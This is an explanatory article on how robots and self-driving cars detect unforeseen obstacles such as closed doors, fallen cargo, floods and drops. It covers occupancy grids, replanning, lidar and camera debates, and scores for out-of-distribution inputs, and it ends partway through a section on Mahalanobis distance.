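# Detecting unforeseen obstacles in autonomous navigation, and the out-of-distribution problem in perception

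## How robots and vehicles perceive their way, and what counts as an unforeseen obstacle

Autonomous navigation means moving a robot or vehicle from one place to another without a person at the controls. The machine has to locate itself, choose a route and avoid hitting anything. Engineers have good methods for this when they know beforehand what the machine will meet, but they do not know this in an office building or on a public road. People shut doors, road crews close ramps, loads fall off lorries and rain floods underpasses. An unforeseen obstacle is anything that blocks the planned path or makes it unsafe, and that was not accounted for in the design, the map or the training data.

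Much of the difficulty is in perception, the software that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. Most of this software now consists of models trained on examples, which are reliable only on inputs that resemble those examples. On other inputs, they can produce wrong outputs with high confidence scores.

Two cases recur in this subject. In one, an indoor robot heads for a room whose doorway is open on its map, but finds the door shut. In the other, a car on a motorway approaches a load that has fallen from a lorry, and the images used to train the car's software contain nothing like it. Both machines have to stop or go round. The robot can probably recognise a door, so its problem is an outdated map. The car's map is correct, but its software has no category for the object in its lane.

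### From sensors to control

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In a car, the sensors are typically cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Perception converts their readings into statements such as "road surface here" and "car there, 40 metres ahead". A prediction module estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and speed that avoid them, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

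Each stage works only from the output of the stage before it. If perception labels the fallen load as road surface, the planner gets no signal to brake. If perception labels it as a car, the planner will keep its distance, but the prediction module may forecast that the "car" is about to move off with the traffic. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, describe the same chain in a delivery drone, along with a household robot arm in which a single network turns camera images directly into movements. Such an end-to-end design has no perception stage for an engineer to inspect, but it depends just as much on its training examples.

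A map provides information the sensors cannot get from the machine's current position, such as which room lies beyond the corridor, where the motorway exit is, or how the lane continues after the bend. Relying on the map means assuming that none of this has changed. Nardi (2019), in *Long-Term Robot Navigation in Indoor Environments Estimating Patterns in Traversability Changes*, notes that most robot navigation systems plan on a static map and react to anything unexpected by swerving or making a local detour. That works, but the robot does not record what it encountered, and may drive up to the same shut door every afternoon.

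*SLAP* (2015), a paper on replanning when a robot is unsure of its own position, tested the closed-door case in an office building at Texas A&M University. A small wheeled robot with a laptop webcam headed for a goal through a back door that its map showed as open. When it got near and detected that the door was closed, it added an obstacle to the map there and computed a new route through the front door. It removed such obstacles from the map after ten minutes, on the reasonable guess that doors reopen. The experiment is good evidence that the planning half of the problem is tractable, but it provides no evidence about perception, because the researchers had stuck printed markers on the doors and on people's shoes so that the robot would not have to recognise them.

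Without markers, it is harder to tell whether a doorway is blocked, because a door panel can be visible even when the doorway is open. *D-VLC* (2026), a system for teams of robots exploring unknown environments, uses a vision-language model to make this judgment. Such models are trained on large collections of images and text, and can describe a scene and answer questions about it. The system instructs the model not to count a fully open door, a door frame, or a panel beside a passable opening as a blocked doorway.

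### Why a closed-set model has to mislabel the cargo

Perception models describe a scene in two main ways. Object detection draws a box round each object of interest and labels it with a class and a confidence score. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel in the image. Both normally use a fixed list of classes. Cityscapes, a standard dataset of labelled street scenes, has 19 classes for training and testing segmentation models, including road, car and person. A closed-set model is one that must assign every input to one class on such a list.

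The arithmetic at the end of a segmentation network shows why the fallen load gets one of the listed names. Take a network with only three classes, and suppose that for one pixel of the load it computes raw scores of 4 for road, 1 for car and 0 for person. The usual last step, called softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 0.94

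The pixel's share for road is 94%. The three shares always add up to 100%, so nothing is left for "none of these". The shares depend only on the differences between the scores, so they don't show how weak the evidence was overall. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 would also have given 94% road.

Object detectors fail a little differently. Their training rewards boxes around the listed classes and penalises boxes anywhere else, so a detector may draw no box around the load and treat it as background, which can be worse for the planner than a wrong label.

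Classifiers commonly assign unknown things to known categories with high confidence, which some researchers have nicknamed "arrogance". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviews a line of research that began with this observation. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reports the same behaviour in the classification of individual pixels, and gives lost cargo, wildlife and road debris as the cases where it matters.

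### Training distributions and how inputs depart from them

A model's training examples are samples from its training distribution. This distribution is a joint probability p(x, y), which describes how often an input x, such as an image, occurs together with a correct answer y, such as the right label for each pixel. Standard machine learning assumes that the inputs a model receives after deployment are drawn independently from the same distribution. Yang and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, and it fails on public roads in at least two ways.

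Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers are still among the known classes. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each answer given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. The usual example is a model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Hodge and colleagues list less obvious causes: a degrading camera mount, rain heavier than the designers allowed for, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

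Semantic shift occurs when the input contains an object that belongs to none of the model's classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a model that never learned bicycles, nightfall is a covariate shift, and an unfamiliar load on an unlit motorway is both. The model should still classify known objects correctly at night, but it should reject the input when it encounters the unfamiliar load, because none of its classes would be correct.

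"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is the umbrella term for all this, and Sinha and colleagues distinguish two meanings that are easily confused. In the first, the inputs now arriving come from a different distribution than the training inputs did, so average performance may change. The second, which they call functional uncertainty, concerns which individual inputs a particular model can be trusted on. The second problem can occur without the first. Even if nothing about the world has changed since training, a model may do badly on a rare input because the finite sample it learned from contained few or no examples like it.

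Fallen cargo shows why this matters. Lorries have always dropped loads, so a mattress or a bundle of pipes on the carriageway may be new to the model only because the fleet collecting the training images never drove past one, not because the world has changed. One could therefore argue that the load is in-distribution under the population meaning. A passenger would care about the competence meaning, under which the load is out-of-distribution because the model clearly cannot handle it.

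Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD), as both Sinha and colleagues and Shoeb and colleagues state. Shoeb and colleagues reserve "OOD" for objects from unknown categories and call a rare instance of a known category, such as an oddly shaped vehicle, an anomaly, which a model may or may not classify correctly. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case, the industry's term for a rare and difficult situation, solely by the data, as an input whose probability under the training set is close to zero. By this definition, fog stops being a corner case once the training set contains enough of it. Researchers also use "label shift" in different senses. Sinha and colleagues illustrate it with a pedestrian detector moved to a country that has more pedestrians, while Hodge and colleagues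 use the arrival of a new class. A definition broad enough for this literature is that an OOD input is one unlike those the training distribution produces, on which a learned model's output may be unreliable.

Safety engineers also define a system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is approved to operate. Outside the ODD, the arguments for the system's safety no longer apply. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector built for Europe to show that the ODD and the training distribution do not coincide. A Chinese sign is outside this detector's ODD, but even a European sign inside it can be out of distribution for the model, either because it appears in only a handful of training images or because the training process failed to capture it even though the images covered it. An operator can exclude fog or snow from the ODD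 and keep the cars parked when the forecast is bad, but fallen cargo can't be forecast, so any ODD that includes motorways also includes fallen cargo.

### Five kinds of unforeseen obstacle

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) ranks difficult situations by how hard they are to detect, from dead camera pixels up to whole traffic scenarios. Sorting these situations by what is wrong with the path is more useful for a machine that has to get past them, and it gives five kinds.

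The fallen load and the bear that Breitenstein and colleagues place in the middle of a residential street are both unknown objects. Such objects are the standard OOD input in the research literature, and they cause a semantic shift confined to one patch of an otherwise ordinary image.

A storm-felled tree across the road is a known object in an unusual place, and whether it is OOD depends on the model. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a model whose output depends on location may handle the tree as badly as an unknown object. A model whose output does not depend on location will label it "tree" as usual, so for that model it is not a corner case. The planner must still treat a tree in the lane as something to stop for.

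A closed door and a closed motorway ramp are both cases of a changed map. CBS News reported in 2026, in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, that Waymo robotaxis had driven past ramp-closure signs. Doors, signs and cones are familiar objects, and a camera image of them need not be OOD in any sense. The closure is unexpected because the image disagrees with the map. If doors follow a pattern, a closed one may even be partly predictable. In Nardi's example, an open kitchen in an office suggests that people are having coffee and that their office doors are shut. The method assumes that such patterns exist and learns them from what the robot sees on its runs, so that the robot can estimate which passages out of sight are blocked. In the experiments, this led in the long run to shorter routes than always trying the shortest path first.

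A flooded lane cannot be crossed, but nothing stands up from the road, and a model without a class for floodwater may well label it as road. Failures can also occur after the water is detected. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, concerns cars that on faster roads might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross.

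The last kind is missing ground, such as an open trench, a stairwell or the edge of a loading dock. Breitenstein and colleagues list no example of it, though a flight of stairs going down is an everyday hazard for an indoor robot. If the robot's only laser scanner sweeps a level plane a hand's breadth above the floor, the beam passes over the drop at the top of the stairs, and the scan is the same as it would be in front of an open stretch of corridor. The scan is familiar and contains no trace of the drop, so no measure of unfamiliarity computed from it could give a warning.

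Of the five, only the unknown object is reliably OOD for the perception model. The fallen tree and the flood may or may not be, depending on the training data. The closed door usually is not, and the stairwell can be in-distribution. An unfamiliar scene may also contain no obstacle. Breitenstein and colleagues count a railway crossing with its gates open as a novel scenario if none appeared in the model's training data, though it is safe to drive across. They also class a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly. Schmidt and colleagues object to this kind of classification because some BMW and Daimler systems that drive without constant supervision operate only in traffic jams. Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting obstacles are therefore different tasks, and a machine with a detector for one may still need a detector for the other.

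### Five views on how to cope

Engineers often combine several approaches to unforeseen obstacles. One is to measure whether the space ahead is free without identifying what is in it, for example with an occupancy grid (a map of small cells, each holding the probability that something solid fills it). Another is to compute an OOD score, a number meant to be high for an unfamiliar image, object or pixel, and to treat high scores as a warning. Developers with large fleets tend to favour training on more driving and simulation until few situations are unfamiliar. A more recent proposal is to have a general-purpose model, such as a vision-language model, interpret the odd scene much as a person would, from broad knowledge of things like doors, cones and floods. The last approach assumes that perception will sometimes fail. It combines a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm when the system's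 outputs are not to be trusted, with a fallback that is safe when the alarm goes off, such as stopping, pulling over or asking a person.

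## First view: measure whether the space ahead is free

Planning a path requires knowing which parts of the road or floor are free, but often not what occupies the rest. A car at motorway speed should respond in much the same way to a mattress, a fridge or a bundle of pipes, which is a reason to measure free space directly. A laser pulse reflects off an object that appears in no training set just as it reflects off a car, so the measurement doesn't require a list of classes or force an unfamiliar object into one of them.

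Carnegie Mellon University's history page *Occupancy Grids in 1984* describes the grid method as one that "mapped locations rather than objects". The laboratory developed it after a decade of guiding robots by stereo vision, in which a program finds small distinctive patches in two or more camera images and works out where they are. Martin and Moravec (1996), in *Robot Evidence Grids*, recall that these programs failed about once every hundred metres, because an early mistake about one patch spoiled every later step. The robot still could not cross a room reliably, whereas the first grid program succeeded every time. This is the laboratory's account of its own invention, tested in surroundings that hardly moved, but the explanation is plausible because a program using a grid does not decide what is where until many readings have come in.

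### Occupancy grids and log-odds

In *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, Moravec and Elfes (1984) used cheap sonar units made for the autofocus of Polaroid cameras. Each unit sends out sound in a cone about 30 degrees wide and measures the distance to the nearest thing that reflects it. A reading of 3 metres means the cone is probably empty out to 3 metres and something solid lies on the arc at that distance, but one reading isn't enough to work out where on the arc it is.

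They mounted a ring of 24 sensors on a robot called Neptune and divided the floor into cells six inches (15 cm) wide. As the robot moved, regions measured as empty from one position ruled out parts of the arcs measured from another, until mostly walls and furniture remained. Cells without readings stayed "unknown". A few hundred readings gave a map of a thousand square feet (about 93 square metres), with objects placed to within a foot.

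The original version kept two numbers for each cell, one for "empty" and one for "occupied". Elfes (1989), in *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation*, uses a single probability that starts at 0.5 and changes with each reading by Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability p that something fills the cell divided by the probability 1 − p that nothing does:

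new odds = old odds × (chance of this reading if the cell is occupied / chance of this reading if it is empty)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. At p = 0.5, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. A reading that would by itself give a 0.7 probability of "occupied" adds ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, and one that would give 0.3 subtracts 0.85. Starting from 0, three 0.7 readings bring the log-odds to 2.55, a probability of e^2.55 / (1 + e^2.55), or about 0.93.

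Different kinds of sensors can share a grid, because the program only has to add their contributions. In one run that Martin and Moravec describe, stereo vision missed the left edge of a barrel because it had so little contrast against the background, but sonar detected the barrel. Where two sensors strongly contradict each other, the sum moves back towards zero, which means "unknown". Martin and Moravec consider this correct, since "unknown" accurately describes a place where the evidence conflicts.

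The addition is valid only if the errors in successive readings are independent, and often they are not. A smooth wall struck at a glancing angle acts as a mirror for sound. The echo comes back late or not at all, and the same thing happens on the next reading from that spot, so the program counts one error several times and raises the probability it assigns to the wrong answer. The laboratory's hand-made sensor model, a table of how much each reading should add to each cell, worked well in a cluttered room, but Martin and Moravec write that it "failed spectacularly" in the hallway outside. They then had a program search for a sensor model that would reproduce a carefully measured map of the hallway. The model it found worked much better there, mainly because it gave each reading less weight, but somewhat less well than it could have in places without mirror-like walls. A later version with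 21 adjustable parameters scored 551 out of a possible 578 on the hallway but overfitted, filling in areas that the sonar could not reach. The method uses no object classes, but its performance still depended on the surroundings it was tuned for.

### What happens at the closed door

A robot with a floor plan can start with a better estimate than a 0.5 probability of being occupied for every cell. Elfes converts the plan into cell probabilities and treats it as one more source of evidence. In an August post on the lessons of its driverless mileage, Waymo (2026) similarly describes its detailed road maps as another input alongside the sensors.

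Suppose the plan gives the cells of an open doorway a 0.1 probability of being occupied, which is a log-odds of −2.20. As the robot approaches, its range sensor gets echoes from a door panel in the doorway. Each echo adds 0.85 to the log-odds, as before.

The planner then needs a penalty for each path through those cells. Martin and Moravec add up −ln(1 − p) over the cells on the path, which penalises the chance of a collision, and then add a constant times the path's length. If the constant is 0.1 per metre and going through another door makes the path 25 metres longer, the extra length adds 2.5 to the penalty.

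| Echoes from the door | Log-odds | Probability occupied | Cost of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 0.89 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 0.95 | 2.95 |

After five echoes the planner still sends the robot toward the shut door, and after six it sends it around. If the detour were longer, the planner would need more echoes before choosing it, which makes no sense because the robot can't pass through a shut door however long the detour is. Navigation software therefore usually treats any cell above some probability of being occupied as impassable. It also widens each obstacle by the robot's radius so that the planner can treat the robot as a point. Engineers call the resulting grid a costmap.

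Finding a new route from scratch is quick in one building but can take minutes on large terrain. Koenig and Likhachev (2002) developed D* Lite, a simpler relative of the earlier D* algorithm, to avoid this delay. It treats every cell the robot has not observed as passable and stores each cell's distance to the goal. When the doorway closes, the algorithm recalculates the distance for each cell beside it by adding the length of a step to each neighbour to that neighbour's stored distance and taking the smallest total. If the result differs from the cell's stored distance, the cell goes into a queue. The algorithm corrects queued cells in order of how short a route through them could be, and stops once the robot's route is right. Cells whose route to the goal never used the door keep their old values. D* was ten to a hundred times faster than repeated full searches, and D* Lite was at least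 as efficient as D* in Koenig and Likhachev's experiments.

If no other route exists, the robot has to wait or ask someone to open the door. Assuming that unobserved cells are passable can also waste time in a building with many doors, because the robot may travel to several shut ones in turn.

If doors open and close over days, the robot's map needs a way to discard old readings. A robot that collected a thousand "empty" readings at a doorway over a week would have a log-odds of −850 there, and would need a thousand contrary readings to return to zero. Programmers commonly limit how far the value can fall. With a limit of −3.5, five echoes raise the cell's probability of being occupied above 0.5. The Texas A&M robot's rule of deleting a closed door from its map after ten minutes has a similar effect.

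Neither remedy uses the door's history. Suppose the back-door route is 30 metres, the front-door route is 50, and a robot that finds the back door shut travels 85 metres in total. Trying the back door first is then shorter on average only if the door is shut less than 36% of the time. A robot can estimate how often the door is shut by counting past observations, separately for mornings and evenings if it has enough data. Nardi's learned patterns can refine the estimate when other doors are in view.

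Driverless cars also need a rule for how long to treat a road as blocked. In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA held its Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars. The organisers gave the teams a digital map of the road network and then blocked some of the roads, so a car had to recognise when it could not get through, turn round and take another route. Boss, the winning car from Carnegie Mellon, added a large penalty to a blocked road in its route planner and reduced the penalty over time, so that it could use the road again later if it had mistaken a queue of traffic for a barrier.

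### Finding whatever rises from the road

Outdoors, the ground also reflects lidar pulses, so the software has to separate the fallen load from the road under it. A common method is to pick three measured points at random, compute the plane through them, and count how many other points lie within, say, 10 cm of it. The program repeats this many times and takes the plane with the most nearby points as the road. It treats points well above that plane as obstacles, whatever object they belong to.

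Stereo cameras allow a similar test. The same spot appears at different positions in the left and right images, and this shift, called disparity, shrinks with distance. On a flat road, lower rows of the image show closer ground, so disparity grows down the image. An upright surface is at the same distance from top to bottom, so its disparity hardly changes. A patch of nearly constant disparity where disparity should be growing is therefore an obstacle.

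Both tests get harder with distance. If the estimated slope of the road is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the computed road surface at 100 metres is off by 17 cm, which can hide a low object or make empty road look like one. Real roads also curve and dip, so engineers fit several planes or a smooth surface. Stereo ranging error grows with the square of distance. For two cameras 30 cm apart, with a focal length equivalent to 2,000 pixels, a quarter-pixel matching error shifts the measured distance by 17 cm at 20 metres and by about 4 metres at 100 metres.

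### Learned occupancy and its own training distribution

Geometric tests cover only the surfaces a sensor can measure, so researchers train networks to predict a complete three-dimensional grid, often from camera images alone. The network labels each voxel, or small cube of space, as empty or as a class such as road or car. It can fill in the far side of a parked van, but because it learns from training data, the fallen load can again be out of distribution.

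*ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a scene with an unknown object labelled "clothing". An existing network, SGN, predicted only a few scattered occupied voxels where the object was, and these received a low OOD score. This is the worst kind of error for a planner, because the space appears to be free.

ProOOD, their addition to such networks, keeps a prototype of every class, which is a running average of the internal features that the network computes for voxels of that class. The prototypes help the network fill in hidden regions and recognize rare classes, to which networks tend to assign unknown objects. ProOOD also uses them to compute an OOD score for each voxel predicted to be solid. The score is the largest of three differences: how far the voxel's features are from the class prototype, how far they are from the average of the same class elsewhere in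 the scene, and a similar difference in the raw class scores. The method requires no examples of unknown objects.

The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises, over all possible thresholds, what share of the unknown voxels a method finds and what share of its alarms are correct. Their version gives credit for alarms within a set distance of the object.

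| Test data | Tolerance | Previous method (OccOoD) | ProOOD with SGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images, synthetic objects | 0.8 m | 10.80 | 27.86 |
| 500 images, synthetic objects | 1.2 m | 23.42 | 62.65 |
| 578 images, real objects | 0.8 m | 3.05 | 7.98 |
| 578 images, real objects | 1.2 m | 11.39 | 24.21 |

ProOOD more than doubles the earlier score in every row, but its results are much weaker on real objects than on synthetic ones. The scores also depend heavily on the generous tolerance. An error of 1.2 metres is about a third of a lane's width, enough to determine whether a car can pass.

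Any voxel that the network predicts to be empty automatically receives the lowest OOD score in the scene, which matters more for safety than these figures. If the network misses the load altogether, the score cannot flag it. Such misses are likely. On the standard SemanticKITTI test, the volume that ProOOD with SGN correctly predicts as occupied is only 43% of the total volume that is either predicted to be occupied or actually occupied. Much of that error may lie in hidden regions, where every method has to guess, but a car could hardly rely on this output alone to determine where it can drive.

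Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, start from lidar points instead. Something has reflected the pulse at every point, so the network does not have to predict that the location is occupied, only which points belong to an unexpected object. Their test data come from *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a collection of drives recorded with one lidar and eight cameras. According to *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the collection contains both hazards met in real traffic and objects the researchers placed on purpose, including buckets, chairs and surfboards.

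ReinSeg builds on LIDO, a lidar-only method that scores each point by comparing its features with those of the known classes. ReinSeg divides the ground into squares 25 cm wide. For every square containing lidar points, it uses relevant content from all eight camera images to adjust the features of those points. No adjustment may exceed 10% of the size of the original features. Training used labels for known classes only.

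Average precision, a measure closely related to AUPRC, rose from 27.54% for LIDO to 35.67%. FPR95, the share of normal points wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, fell from 34.85% to 10.61%. These gains overstate what camera images add at run time, because the researchers first trained the lidar model further on normal scans from STU, partly together with the camera branch. Without images, this retrained model already reached an FPR95 of 12.87% and an average precision of 30.02%. With images from a different place on the same drive, average precision fell only to 34.96%, so much of the remaining gain does not seem to depend on images of the right scene.

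The test scans contain 45 anomalous points each on average, and at the 95% setting ReinSeg flags about 10,500 normal points along with them. Nearly all of these false alarms lie on the road surface. A height test like those in older geometric methods might discard many of them, but it could also discard flat debris.

### How far ahead the sensors can measure

The researchers scored ReinSeg only on points between 2.5 and 50 metres away. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs

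30 × 0.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres

to stop. If it first detects the load at 50 metres, it will still be doing about 79 km/h when it gets there. With the same brakes and reaction time, 50 metres is enough only up to about 78 km/h. On a wet road that halves the braking, the stopping distance at 30 metres per second is 165 metres.

At 100 metres, laser beams 0.1 degrees apart are 17 cm apart. A fridge lying on its side, 60 cm high and 180 cm long, would return around 35 points per scan. A block of wood 15 cm across would return one point or none, and a single point is hard to tell from noise. The usual remedy in the grid is to wait for more readings, but a lidar that scans ten times a second takes 0.2 seconds to get from the first reading to the third, and the car travels 6 metres in that time. Waymo (2024) reports a range of up to 500 metres for its sixth-generation sensors, and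 Waymo (2020) wrote that lidar let its trucks detect road debris hundreds of metres ahead. These claims are about range, but how small an object the sensors can detect at that range depends on the beam spacing. Beams 0.1 degrees apart would be 87 cm apart at 500 metres.

Some obstacles return little or nothing at any distance. Clear glass lets most of a laser pulse through, so a grid may mark both the pane and the space behind it as empty. Sonar does reflect off glass, but at a glancing angle the pane acts as an acoustic mirror, like those that caused the early robots to fail. A chain across a driveway has links perhaps a centimetre thick, so it can fall between laser beams, which are 5 cm apart at 30 metres if they are spaced 0.1 degrees apart. A 2025 Waymo recall concerned gates and chains. Still water absorbs part of the laser light and reflects most of the rest away from the car. If the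 reflected light hits a building or tree and returns by the same path, the echo appears to come from below the road. None of these returns gives the depth of the water.

Pits are hard to detect from a distance because the sensor's line of sight into them is shallow. From a sensor 2 metres above the road and 50 metres from a trench half a metre wide, the line of sight just over the near edge drops only 2 cm before it meets the far wall, so the sensor can measure only the top 2 cm of that wall. An indoor robot that tilts a range sensor towards the floor just ahead can detect a drop because the expected echo from the floor is missing, but it has to move slowly enough to stop within that short range.

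The opposite error occurs when something harmless produces a return that looks solid. Steam from a manhole, exhaust on a cold morning and spray behind a lorry all reflect some laser light, and a drifting plastic bag reflects a lot. Braking hard for them on a motorway risks a rear-end collision. Later laser pulses may pass through steam, and radar usually does. A bag is harder to rule out because its size and position could match those of a rock. The claim that a vehicle need not identify an object is therefore wrong in these cases, because the planner must at least determine whether the vehicle can safely hit it.

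### Cameras alone, or lidar and radar as well

Companies disagree about which sensors to use. Waymo announced its sixth-generation vehicles in 2024, with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. In a February post, Waymo (2026) argues that each type covers for the others. Cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar emits its own light and so measures distance in the dark, and radar continues to work in rain and snow. Waymo also claims improvements in heavy road spray and near highly reflective signs, which can distort lidar measurements. Waymo has an obvious interest in promoting its own sensors, and the post gives no rates of missed obstacles.

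Tesla, by contrast, removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022 (Electrek, 2026). Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla's driving software and robotaxis use only cameras, and that Elon Musk in 2019 called lidar "a fool's errand", expensive and unnecessary.

The argument that lidar is too expensive has weakened. According to Electrek, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told an interviewer that each of the company's six hardware generations had cut the price drastically, and according to the February post, lidar is now appearing in ordinary consumer cars. The argument that lidar is unnecessary is stronger. People drive by sight, and cameras resolve far more detail than lidar does. A camera with 5,000 pixels across a 60-degree view samples the scene every 2 cm at 100 metres, compared with every 17 cm for the laser beams above, so the block of wood that returned one lidar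 point would cover about 50 pixels. A camera-only car can also predict occupancy, as the networks behind ProOOD do. But it has to infer the distances that lidar measures, and that inference depends on training.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, takes this point further in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He says better AI cannot fully make up for inadequate sensing, and that when Waymo trained its models, it found visibility far better with all three sensor types than with any of them removed. Axios notes that such standards also favour Waymo's head start, and that advances in AI could still prove him wrong. In an interview reported by TechRadar, Dolgov accepts that cameras alone are reasonable for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance, but he objects that safety then stops improving too early. He gives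 the example of a Waymo car that had a branch caught in its wipers, blocking a camera, and got back to its depot using the remaining sensors.

Supporters of camera-only systems also object that several sensors will sometimes disagree, and the software must then choose between them. ReinSeg's experiments partly support this objection. When the researchers removed the limit on how far camera content could alter the lidar features, average precision fell to 18.43%, well below that of lidar alone, and FPR95 rose to 77.77%. With the limit in place, the system's average precision stayed at least 6 points above LIDO's, even with every camera blacked out. A second sensor can therefore make detection worse if engineers combine the data badly, but this is avoidable, at least on this benchmark.

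There are good physical reasons to add a sensor that measures range for the narrow task of detecting a solid object in the lane at night. It is harder to show that this makes the whole car safer. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise also used lidar and radar, but still suspended operations. Thirumalai told Fortune that nobody can compare Waymo's system statistically with another company's, because comparable safety figures do not exist.

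## Second view: score how unfamiliar the input looks

Supporters of the second view want to detect unknown objects using the perception network that already processes every pixel of every camera frame. Even when the network gives an unknown object the wrong label, the numbers it computes to choose that label often differ from those it computes for familiar things. Software can turn this difference into an OOD score for each pixel and so locate the object in the image, which is called OOD segmentation. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argue in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that a system with such a detector can switch to a cautious fallback or leave the decision to a person. The approach needs no extra sensor. It also doesn't require the hazard to rise above the road, so in principle it could flag a flooded lane that a height test would miss.

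### Scores from the network's outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the largest softmax share, max p(y = k | x). A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. They did not regard the share as a trustworthy probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top digit received 91% on average. They attributed this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between the raw scores (logits) into large differences between the shares. But a detector only has to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and the unfamiliar ones usually received lower values.

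A network with three classes (car, truck and person) might compute logits of 9, 2 and 1 for a pixel of a car, and 4, 1 and 0 for a pixel of a sofa on the road. A pixel of a delivery van might get 9, 9 and 1, because vans look like both cars and trucks.

| Score | Car | Sofa | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (low = unfamiliar) | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Entropy (high = unfamiliar) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
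| Maximum logit (low = unfamiliar) | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Energy (high = unfamiliar) | −9.00 | −4.07 | −9.69 |

Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly the shares are spread. Here it can range from 0 to ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Both maximum softmax and entropy rank the van as less familiar than the sofa, so any threshold that flags the sofa also flags the van. The maximum logit falls from 9 to 4 for the sofa and stays at 9 for the van.

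Hendrycks and colleagues found the same effect in large classifiers, which spread probability over look-alike classes even for ordinary pictures. They measured how often each score ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, replacing maximum softmax with maximum logit raised this rate by only 0.14 percentage points. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, the same change raised it from 76% to 86%.

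The energy score uses all the logits z₁, z₂ and so on:

E(x) = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows why energy keeps information that softmax loses. The logarithm of the maximum softmax share equals the maximum logit plus the energy. For the sofa this is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, and e^−0.07 is about 0.94. Familiar inputs tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number received softmax shares of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones, softmax wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images and energy 33%.

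These scores take almost no computation. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) points out that a developer can add one to a perception network bought from a supplier, without access to its weights or training data. Because logits run higher for some classes than for others, one refinement standardizes the maximum logit by subtracting its average for the predicted class and dividing by its standard deviation for that class.

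All of these methods work only if an unfamiliar object produces logits that are low or spread out. If the sofa resembles a car enough to produce logits of 9, 2 and 1, no function of the logits can distinguish it from a car. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described maximum softmax as a general-purpose baseline that was not trivial to beat. Later methods have beaten it by a wide margin on road images, and it now serves mainly as a component of those methods.

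### Distance, disagreement and density

Logits mostly reflect what separates the known classes from one another. An object unlike anything in training can therefore lie far on the "car" side of the boundary between cars and people, and receive a confident label. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured distance in the network's feature space instead. The features f(x) are the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. For each class c, they averaged the features of its training images to get a mean μ_c. They also computed one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which describes how much the features vary within a class. The score is

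M(x) = max over c of [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

The expression in brackets is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much the training images vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features average 10 and 2 for cars, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The squared distance from the car average is (4 / 2)² = 4 for an input at (14, 2) and (2 / 0.5)² = 16 for an input at (10, 4). The second input is closer in ordinary distance but much less like a car.

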